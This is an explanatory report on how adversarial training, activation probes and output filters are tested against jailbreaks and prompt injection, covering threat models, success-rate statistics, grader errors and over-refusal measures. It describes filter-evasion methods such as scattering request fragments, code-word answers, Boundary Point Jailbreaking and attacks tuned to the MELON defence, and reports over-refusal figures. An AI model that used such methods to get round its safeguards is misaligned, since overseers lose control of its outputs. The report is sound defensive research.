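# Testing adversarial training and output filtering against adversarial attacks

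## What the defences are and what they are tested against

Adversarial training and output filtering are defences against adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI model fail. In adversarial training, the developer shows the model such inputs during training and corrects its behaviour on them. An output filter is a separate classifier that reads each answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that developers of large language models often combine trained-in safeguards with filters. Developers want to stop users from getting help with weapons or computer crime, and to stop outsiders from turning a model against the person it is working for. Testing whether a defence does this requires attacking it, and the result depends a good deal on who attacks and with what means.

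### One request, step by step

A user might ask a commercial chatbot for a password-stealing program, using a story to disguise the request's purpose.

On a heavily guarded service, an input filter reads the request before the model does, so it cannot take the answer into account. Simple filters look for keywords. Others measure how improbable the text is as ordinary language, which can expose the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. Still others run a classifier trained to recognise attacks. The filter can block the request, or the service can paraphrase it to try to break the attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the input filter of the AI company Anthropic by scattering fragments of a harmful request through harmless material and leaving the model to reassemble them.

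The service then combines the request with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and passes both to the model. A defence can change this text too, for instance by repeating the rules or marking which passages are trusted.

The model's response depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A defence that works through training changes those weights, which affects the response to every request, including harmless ones. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) warns that retraining a model for safety can damage its general ability. If the training has worked, the model refuses the request despite the story.

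An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that gives a harm score after every token of the request and of the answer. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. When the score crosses a threshold, the system can stop the answer, steer it towards something safe or send it for a closer check. The probe itself does not change the model's computation, and it adds little of its own because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users, though they gave the probe an extra graphics processor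 of its own. Google already uses probes against misuse in public versions of its Gemini model, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

The output filter is the last defence. It reads the answer as text and can withhold it or cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier read the request and another read the answer while the model was still writing it. Checking an answer as it streams avoids a delay for the user, but if the filter flags the answer only in the last paragraph, the user has already seen the earlier ones. A filter that reads only the answer can also miss disguised content. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to answer in code words that looked innocent by themselves, so Anthropic's newer filters read the answer together with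 the request.

Real services omit or reorder stages. In Anthropic's 2026 system, for example, a probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a text classifier.

The password thief has to get past every stage the service uses. If three stages each missed one attack in ten, and missed them independently, one attack in a thousand would get through. But independence is a doubtful assumption. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. An attacker who knows about the filters will also look for a single input that gets past all of them.

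### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Research on these attacks began with classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. NIST traces early demonstrations to 2004, when researchers fooled the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks. They used the model's gradients, which give the direction of change in the input that affects the output most. A change to an image can be too small for a person to notice and still make the classifier assign the image to whatever class the attacker chose.

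Attacks on language models need not be so subtle, since the disguised request does not have to resemble any innocent original. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, put this in symbols. Let M be the model and P a harmful prompt that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T, sends T(P) in place of P, and receives the response R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if

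Judge(R, P) = true,

where Judge decides whether the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt. Judge compares the response with P and not with T(P), because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows. In practice a grader, either a person or another model, does the judging, and a careless grader can make a defence look much better or worse than it is.

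NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some, such as role-play attacks, exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. In automated attacks, a program varies the prompt, scores the responses and keeps the variants that come closest to succeeding. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry about this kind most because an attacker can use the same method for one question after another.

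In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, a web page or other material that the model will read. The user is honest, and often the victim. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks by users. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model follows it. The damage can be much worse if the model can send messages or delete files.

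The post compares this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types commands into a form that expects data. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes what a stranger typed. A language model has no such separation, and predicts the next token from a single sequence that contains both the recruiter's text and the candidate's. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection entirely, and advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

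### Refusal training and adversarial training

Nearly every commercial chatbot has had some refusal training. The developer collects harmful requests and trains the model to imitate good refusals, or has people compare the model's answers and rewards the kind they prefer. Either way, the model learns to decline requests like those in the training data, but it may still answer the same request when it is put in an unfamiliar form.

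In adversarial training, developers search for those forms and train the model on them. In the password thief example, refusal training might pair the plain request with a refusal. Adversarial training would first find a story that gets the model to comply with the request, then train the model to refuse the story too. Developers can train a classifier the same way, by adding altered images or disguised prompts to the training data with their correct labels. An output filter can therefore be adversarially trained too, so the two defences overlap.

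For adversarial training, a developer can collect attacks once and train on them, or run a fresh search against the current version of the model at every step, so that the attacks change as the model improves. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue from the history of image classifiers that only a search inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the range of attacks that the search covers. Some methods for language models, including one described in *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defences, search over the numbers that represent words instead of the words themselves. Such a search covers inputs that nobody could type, so it takes a test to show whether the protection carries over to real prompts.

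### What counts as model-intrinsic

The term "model-intrinsic defence" has no settled meaning. In its broad sense, it covers any defence that works through the model's weights, or on its inputs, activations and outputs as it answers. Many authors use the term more narrowly and count filters as external. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) does so because a filter treats the model as a black box, and *Bleeding Pathways* likens filters to the firewalls that protect websites. The distinction reflects an engineering difference, since a developer can attach the same text filter to many models, while each model needs its own safety training.

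Probes do not fit the division between intrinsic and external defences. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, defines a guardrail as something that monitors and controls a model's interactions without altering its weights, which places probes with the filters. Xu and colleagues divide defences by what the defender has to see, which places the monitoring of internal representations with retraining. Anthropic's 2026 system combines the two sides in its final score. Once the probe has escalated an exchange, the system adds the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, to the text classifier's score, weighted at 0.45. Labelling one part intrinsic and the other external would not help a tester determine whether the system blocks attacks.

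The wide sense also suits testing better because an attacker on a live service faces the model and its filters together. Testers may underrate the service's protection if they test only the trained model, but if they test only the service, they may miss that the model itself refuses very little. That matters as soon as a filter fails or the company offers the model without it.

Account bans and identity checks fall outside even the wide sense of the term. NIST lists them under monitoring and response, separately from safety training and the detection of harmful exchanges. They act on the person, usually after the event, and don't change the model's answer to any particular input, so a test of whether a given input draws out a harmful answer cannot measure them. But they affect how many attempts an attacker gets before losing access, so a tester has to account for them when deciding how many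 attempts to assume.

### The threat model

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, resources and access. Without one, a claim that a defence works has no definite meaning.

NIST distinguishes four attacker goals: putting a system out of service, making it act against its purpose, extracting private information, and enabling misuse. Jailbreaks mostly serve misuse, while attackers who use prompt injection more often want private data or an unauthorised action. A tester also has to specify whether the attacker wants one harmful answer or a universal jailbreak, because a single answer is much easier to get and a defence may prevent only the universal jailbreak.

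Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker succeed more often, even with the same access. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions again. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence. When they added a description of how MELON works, the success rate rose to 95%, because the search found injections that took effect only in the first run.

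An attacker's budget can consist of queries to the model, computing power, money or hours of expert work. Alfano and colleagues ran an automated attacker against their company's model on 100 harmful cyber objectives, keeping the defences fixed. The attacker achieved half of the objectives with 30 queries per objective and 84% with 256. PAIR, an older automated method, needed 131 queries per objective to achieve half and reached only 54% with 256. A success rate therefore means little without the number of queries and the method of attack.

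Access comes in three main levels, which Nasr and colleagues define as follows.

| Level of access | What the attacker can see | Where an attacker might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to weights | Every parameter and activation, and the gradients | A model that anyone can download |
| Access to output scores | The answer, plus the probabilities or confidence scores behind it | A programming interface that returns scores |
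| Access to text only | The finished answer | An ordinary chat window |

An attacker with full access can change the system as well as inspect it. NIST notes that an attacker who can modify the weights can train the refusals away, and a person who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters. Testers assume full access even for closed services, where it may overstate what attackers can do, because it shows them the worst case. Attacks developed on an open model also sometimes work on a closed one.

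Anthropic's own tests show that a defence can pass under one threat model and fail under another. Cunningham and colleagues offered outside attackers bounties for jailbreaks against a two-stage filter on Claude Opus 4. The target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 569,000 queries, the attackers found five methods that each got the model to answer more than five of the questions in worrying detail. No single method got answers to all the questions at the level of a model without safeguards, so the filter passed the test for universal jailbreaks. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

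### Attacks that nobody has tried

The bounty result was an accurate record of what those attackers had achieved, but it could not show what better-equipped people would achieve later. Every test by attack has this limit, because a defence has to hold against future attacks as well as the ones that testers or others have already thought of.

There are too many possible inputs to check them all. GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack, searches for a 20-token string to add to a harmful request. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings. Gradients make the search far better than random guessing, but when it fails, a successful string may still exist, and so may a different kind of attack, such as a persuasive story.

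Cryptographers face a similar problem and deal with it by proof. They define security against every attacker within a stated limit on computation, including attackers whose methods nobody has invented. NIST points out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs of security. Testers therefore rely on experiments, where one successful attack shows that a defence is breakable under the conditions of the test. When attacks fail, the evaluation can at most, in the words of Nasr and colleagues, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly a failed attack supports the defence depends on how capable the attacker was and how hard they tried.

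NIST cautions that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that an assessment may change when new attacks appear or the developer trains the model further. It recommends that developers keep testing models after release.

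## Measuring attack success and wrongful refusals

Most tests of a defence measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the defence blocks. A tester needs both because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

### Attempts and goals

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and gets 20 harmful answers, each to a different request. The attack success rate is 2% if measured over the 1,000 attempts, but 20% if measured over the 100 goals.

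Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. For this reason *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) draws several responses to each adversarial input and takes the highest score among them as the measure of success. A real attacker would also keep the one answer that helps and ignore the refusals. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

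1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a p = 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A defence that stops 98 attempts in 100 therefore offers little protection against someone who can try 100 times.

The formula also assumes that every goal is equally hard. If the average success rate is 2% because two goals in 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, retrying gains nothing. Real results fall between these two cases. In the cyber test by Alfano and colleagues, the attacker achieved half of its goals with 30 queries per goal. If the goals were equally hard and the queries independent, it would have achieved 99.7% of them with 256 queries per goal, but it achieved 84%. Some goals were probably much harder than others, or later queries repeated ideas that had already failed. A tester therefore has to measure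 the success rate after 100 attempts by making that many attempts, instead of calculating it with the formula.

### What the attacker spent

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine two models asked for a defamatory article. One writes it at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the attacker gets ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both models.

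The number of attempts is only a partial measure of an attacker's effort, because some attempts take more computation than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations that an attack requires. Running L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations. Their attack that needs the least computation picks one of eight ready-made ways to disguise the prompt, such as a role-play, so each step requires one answer from the target model and one verdict from a grader. PAIR also needs a second model to rewrite the prompt. GCG computes gradients and tries 128 candidate strings at every step.

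They then plot the share of goals achieved against the average computation used per goal, and find how much computation the attack needs to achieve half of the goals. All three attacks achieved every goal within ten steps against the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. But to achieve half of the goals, GCG needed about 59 trillion operations per goal, while the ready-made disguises needed about 9 trillion. Going from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models increased the computation needed twentyfold for GCG but less than threefold for the disguises.

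The same study compared the Qwen3-4B model with a version that had further safety training. The share of goals achieved within ten steps was:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With further safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made disguises | 86% | 83% |

A tester who ran only PAIR would have concluded that the training helped, while one who ran only GCG would have concluded that it did harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the developers trained the model on natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

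Measuring an attack's difficulty by computation leaves out human work, which is often most of the effort in a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measures difficulty in time instead, reporting five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of safety evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend fixing the attempt budget before the test, whatever the unit. Otherwise a tester can stop wherever the result looks best.

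Results at several budgets also help expose a broken test. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, recall that researchers working on image classifiers learned to check that attacks did better with more computation. If an attack does not improve, it may be faulty, in which case its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

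### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. To score an attack on a language model, a grader has to judge free text, and Schwinn and colleagues point out that many answers fall between refusal and help. For example, a model may agree to a request and then get the facts wrong.

Human labels are the usual standard for checking other graders, but they depend on the instructions the labellers receive. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people scored 6,642 answers on a five-point scale, and partial compliance counted as harmful even if the instructions in the answer would not have worked. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, used a stricter standard. Its labellers counted an answer only if it was specific, usable and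 relevant to the original goal. Two labellers working separately reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the labellers were not subject experts and did not have to establish that the answers were correct.

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most studies use a language model as the grader. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same 900 answers and the same grading instructions. The share of answers they labelled as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The lowest figure came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On a second set of 900 answers, it labelled none as compliant, yet its labels still matched those of the study's reference grader 78% of the time. Agreement was high because most of the answers were refusals, which are easy to recognise.

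The small graders had classed most of the harmful answers as "evasive". Many of the attacks framed the request as fiction, and the grading instructions listed a retreat into fiction as a form of evasion. Bin Safi recommends that researchers publish the number of answers in each class. Anyone who saw 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones would know to read some of the evasive ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same Llama model as their grader, but for a yes-or-no verdict. It did not miss every success there, since some of their attack success rates reached 100%, but it may have counted some failed attacks as successes.

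The definition of success matters as much as the choice of grader. The reference grader classified 52.0% of the first 900 answers as something other than refusals, but only 16.9% as compliance. A study that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would report a success rate about three times as high as one that counted only compliance.

Rubrics make the standard more concrete. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues first put each harmful question to a model without safeguards. Another model then listed the key information in the first model's answers. A grader counted how many of the listed items appeared in the attacker's answer and compared the count with the unguarded model's average. If that average was 12 items and the threshold was half, an answer with six would count as a success. This filters out answers that sound willing but contain no key information.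 But whether half the information is enough to help an attacker may depend on what that attacker already knows.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 1% of attempts. The grader recognises 90% of the successes, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 3% of the failures. The measured success rate is then

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0387,

or about 3.9%. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged answers are real successes, because failures are so much more common.

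If the tester knows the grader's error rates, the calculation can be reversed:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In this example, the correction gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87, which is 1% again. But when attacks rarely succeed, the result is very sensitive to the grader's false positive rate. If that rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same measurement would imply a true success rate of 2.1%, and if it were 4%, the formula would give a negative number. So to confirm that a strong defence fails very rarely, a tester needs people to read the flagged answers, as well as a sample of the unflagged ones to find successes the grader missed.

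Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against 600 human labels. The grader scored each answer on compliance, relevance and the share of rubric items present, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer passed on all three. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those error rates, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would have a measured rate of 39%, while one with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 3%. The grader therefore makes a defence look worse than it is when the true attack success rate is below about 9%, and better when it is above.

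*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four established grading models on a sample in which half the answers were harmful, and they did only slightly better than guessing. On some requests, the graders were mostly wrong even though they nearly all agreed. The sample was harder to grade than a normal one because it contained only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. The graders would therefore be right much more often on a full set of answers. But attack success rates are calculated by counting flagged answers, so mistakes on those answers matter most.

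### Attacks that exploit the grader

Repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed, but they also give the grader more chances to record a false success. Suppose a defence is perfect, but the grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers. If the tester makes 100 independent attempts at each goal and counts the goal as achieved at the first flag, the defence will appear to have failed on about 95% of the goals (1 − 0.97^100).

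The Best-of-N attack repeatedly makes small random changes to a prompt and keeps the answer that a grader rates most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested it with up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people also judged harmful. Other attacks use the grader's score to guide their search, so they can end up producing text that the grader rates as harmful, whether or not it would help anyone cause harm.

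Human attackers also game the grading when money depends on it. Sharma and colleagues paid outside attackers for answers that reached half of the unguarded model's rubric score. Many of the best submissions reworded the harmful question until it was nearly innocent, or drew out very long answers that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that grading had been the weakest part of their system. That conclusion may slightly understate the filters' weakness, since a rewording that still produced the dangerous steps would be a real bypass. In later automated tests, the researchers also required a grader to confirm that the answer addressed the original harmful question.

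One remedy is to have people, or a grader that wasn't used in the attack, check the final answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Small counts

Five successes in 100 attempts give a rate of 5%, but another 100 attempts might easily give two successes or nine. The usual textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for counts this small. With no successes at all, it runs from zero to zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate r in n attempts, its limits are

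[r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Five successes in 100 give an interval from 2.2% to 11.2%.

If all n attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as approximately 3/n, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the true success rate p. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 more attempts would probably succeed at least once.

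Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks drawn at random from more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques. If none of the 1,000 works, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 0.3%. Even at that low rate, about 300,000 of the possible combinations could work.

The calculation is justified in that case because the attacks are drawn at random, which is true of few tests. An attacker usually chooses the next prompt based on the last answer, and people copy each other's tricks. Ten versions of the same story are also likely to fail together. If the m attempts at each goal have a correlation of c, the equivalent number of independent attempts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)c. With ten attempts at each of 100 goals and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. Even a correct interval applies only to attacks drawn in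 the same way as those in the test.

Anthropic's bounty programmes yielded few successful attack methods from hundreds of thousands of queries. Cunningham and colleagues counted the methods that got answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against an older system with separate input and output filters, and two in 226,000 against a newer filter that read the request and answer together. The newer filter's rate per query was less than half as high. It may well be the better design, but these counts are weak evidence for that. If the two systems were equally easy to break and discoveries were independent, a split at least this favourable to the newer filter would still occur about a quarter of the time.

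### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Researchers agree that a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a domain, but they set different thresholds for what counts. Sharma and colleagues require it to work on the "vast majority" of queries and produce highly detailed answers. They reason that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell which answers are wrong.

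Cunningham and colleagues' definition refers to a majority of target queries, but in their tests they also look for a method that answers all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of a domain's 72 goals, though they write "more than 75%" in their summary and "at least 75%" in their methods section. The table applies these thresholds to a method that works on three-quarters of the questions, such as six out of eight.

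| Threshold | Is a method that works on 75% universal? |
|---|---|
| A majority of queries (Cunningham and colleagues' definition) | Yes |
| All eight queries at half the unguarded detail (Cunningham and colleagues' tests) | No |
| 75% of a domain's goals (Timm and colleagues) | Only if exactly 75% is enough |

Whether an attack counts as a universal jailbreak can depend on the definition used. Bounty hunters found five methods against Anthropic's two-stage filter, and each got answers to more than five of the eight questions. All five were universal jailbreaks under the definition that requires answers to most of the questions. None got answers to all eight in as much detail as an unguarded model gives, so none would count under a standard that required this.

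Requiring an attack to work on every question makes the result depend on the hardest one. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of ten questions, and only four contained answers to the hardest. The requirement also greatly lowers the success rate of unreliable methods. If a method had an independent 90% chance of working on each of eight questions, it would work on at least six of them 96% of the time, but on all eight only 43% of the time.

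Grading errors also affect the threshold. Timm and colleagues found that their grader missed 33% of real successes in biology. If it missed every kind of successful answer equally often, a method that worked on every biological goal would score about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses are probably uneven, since a full and explicit answer is easier to recognise than a hedged one. Even so, they make a count of zero universal jailbreaks in biology less reassuring.

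### False refusals

A false refusal rate can be tiny while nearly all of the blocked requests are legitimate. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which ten are harmful, and its filter blocks 5,000 (0.05%). Even if the filter catches all ten harmful requests, the other 4,990 are mistakes, so only one blocked request in 500 is harmful. For at least half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the filter would have to block no more than about one legitimate request in a million.

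The 0.05% in this example is the share of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' newest system flagged, and the other figures are invented. Most users would hardly notice such a rate, but if a company banned people after a single flag, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. The share of requests flagged also doesn't show whether the filter works, since a filter could miss all ten harmful requests and still flag 5,000 others.

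Lowering a filter's blocking threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate requests, so a fair comparison between two filters holds the false refusal rate fixed. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters after setting each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while raising refusals by at most half a percentage point on WildChat's longer conversations and five points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal.

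Testers need data on wrongful refusals from both ordinary conversations and over-refusal benchmarks. Ordinary conversations show what most users will experience, but they contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal benchmarks concentrate on such requests, so their refusal rates are higher and more relevant to people such as chemists and security researchers. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased false refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

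Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, it might pair a request for a plan to commit a crime with a request for the history of one. It gives a model's answers to the harmful prompts a risk score from 0 to 100, and measures the share of harmless prompts the model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74 and refused 0.5%.

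In Fortress, a harmful prompt gets a risk score of zero if the provider's filter blocks it before the model can respond. Scale AI does not count it as a refusal when the filter blocks a harmless prompt, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect result on both measures. The scores are better suited to comparing models' own refusals than to comparing complete services.

### Loss of ability

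Testers check whether adversarial training has damaged a model's general ability by running the same knowledge, reasoning or programming benchmarks before and after the training. They need to count refusals separately, because most benchmarks score them as wrong answers, which makes a more cautious model look less able.

Small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. On GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of 198 graduate-level science questions, a fall of two percentage points is only about four answers. A tester can detect smaller losses with the same questions by comparing the two versions question by question and by repeating the test to average out the randomness in the answers.

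### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

Disguising text to evade a filter may also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 by putting harmless GPQA Diamond questions through two attacks that scatter a request in fragments and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The questions offer four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore eliminated about 85% of the model's accuracy above chance, and the second about half.

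Such losses are much smaller in newer models, so defenders can take less comfort from them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of biology and science questions. To imitate a determined attacker, they tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points.

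Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the weaker models often failed to decode the question. Stronger models could decode it and still had capacity left to answer. Performance losses were larger on questions that required reasoning. They averaged 21.8% across all the models on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%.

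Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated attack that evades a model's filter with little loss of the model's ability. It searches for text to put in front of a request so that the filter lets it pass, and leaves the question itself in plain language. Zhu and colleagues found that it got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's filters and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Text that fooled the filter more thoroughly did not make the answers any worse. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks could not get past the current filters, so the average loss across all 28 is a poor guide to how much accuracy a successful attack would lose. The study covers one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, and the result for Boundary Point Jailbreaking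 is reason enough to follow that advice.

A correct answer may still add nothing to what the attacker could have found in a library. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. One group of participants works on a task with ordinary tools such as web search, another has the model as well, and the model also attempts the task alone. The uplift ratio is

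U = performance with the model / performance without it.

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio is infinite if nobody can do the task without the model and some people can with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

The ratio should be read together with the two performance figures, since a rise from 1% to 5% and one from 20% to 100% both give a ratio of 5. Such experiments are also slow and need many participants, so a developer could not repeat one for every change to a filter. For ethical reasons, they must use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

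## What can be proved about training and filtering

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, which no experiment can do. Researchers have proved useful guarantees about small changes to images, but much less about protecting language models, where several of the main theorems show what filters cannot do.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as

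min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The network's weights are θ. The loss, L, measures how badly the network does on an example. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set S of allowed changes. For images, S usually contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from the data distribution.

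The maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The minimum is the developer's problem, which is to find weights that keep the loss low even then. The training loop alternates between the two. For each small batch of examples, the program does the following:

1. It adds a random allowed change to each input.
2. It computes how the loss depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
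3. It moves any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to the nearest allowed value, then repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed inputs.

The search for the next batch runs against the updated network. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps and let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each weight update therefore took seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, or roughly eight times the work of ordinary training.

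Step 4 treats the attacked input as fixed, although a different input might become the worst one when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily during training.

If the loss on an example were close to zero for every change in S, no allowed attack could fool the network on that example, whatever method the attacker used. But the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found very similar losses each time, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would not find much higher losses. They acknowledge that isolated, more damaging changes could still exist. Training also does not always get the loss close to zero.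 Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the test images under the strongest attack.

The objective guarantees nothing about changes outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while an attacker changed each pixel's value by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they let the attacker make slightly larger changes. Developers cannot solve this by making S arbitrarily large, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same grey square, and no classifier could then recover the right label. S should contain only changes that leave the correct label the same.

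### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common class.

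Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

from x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

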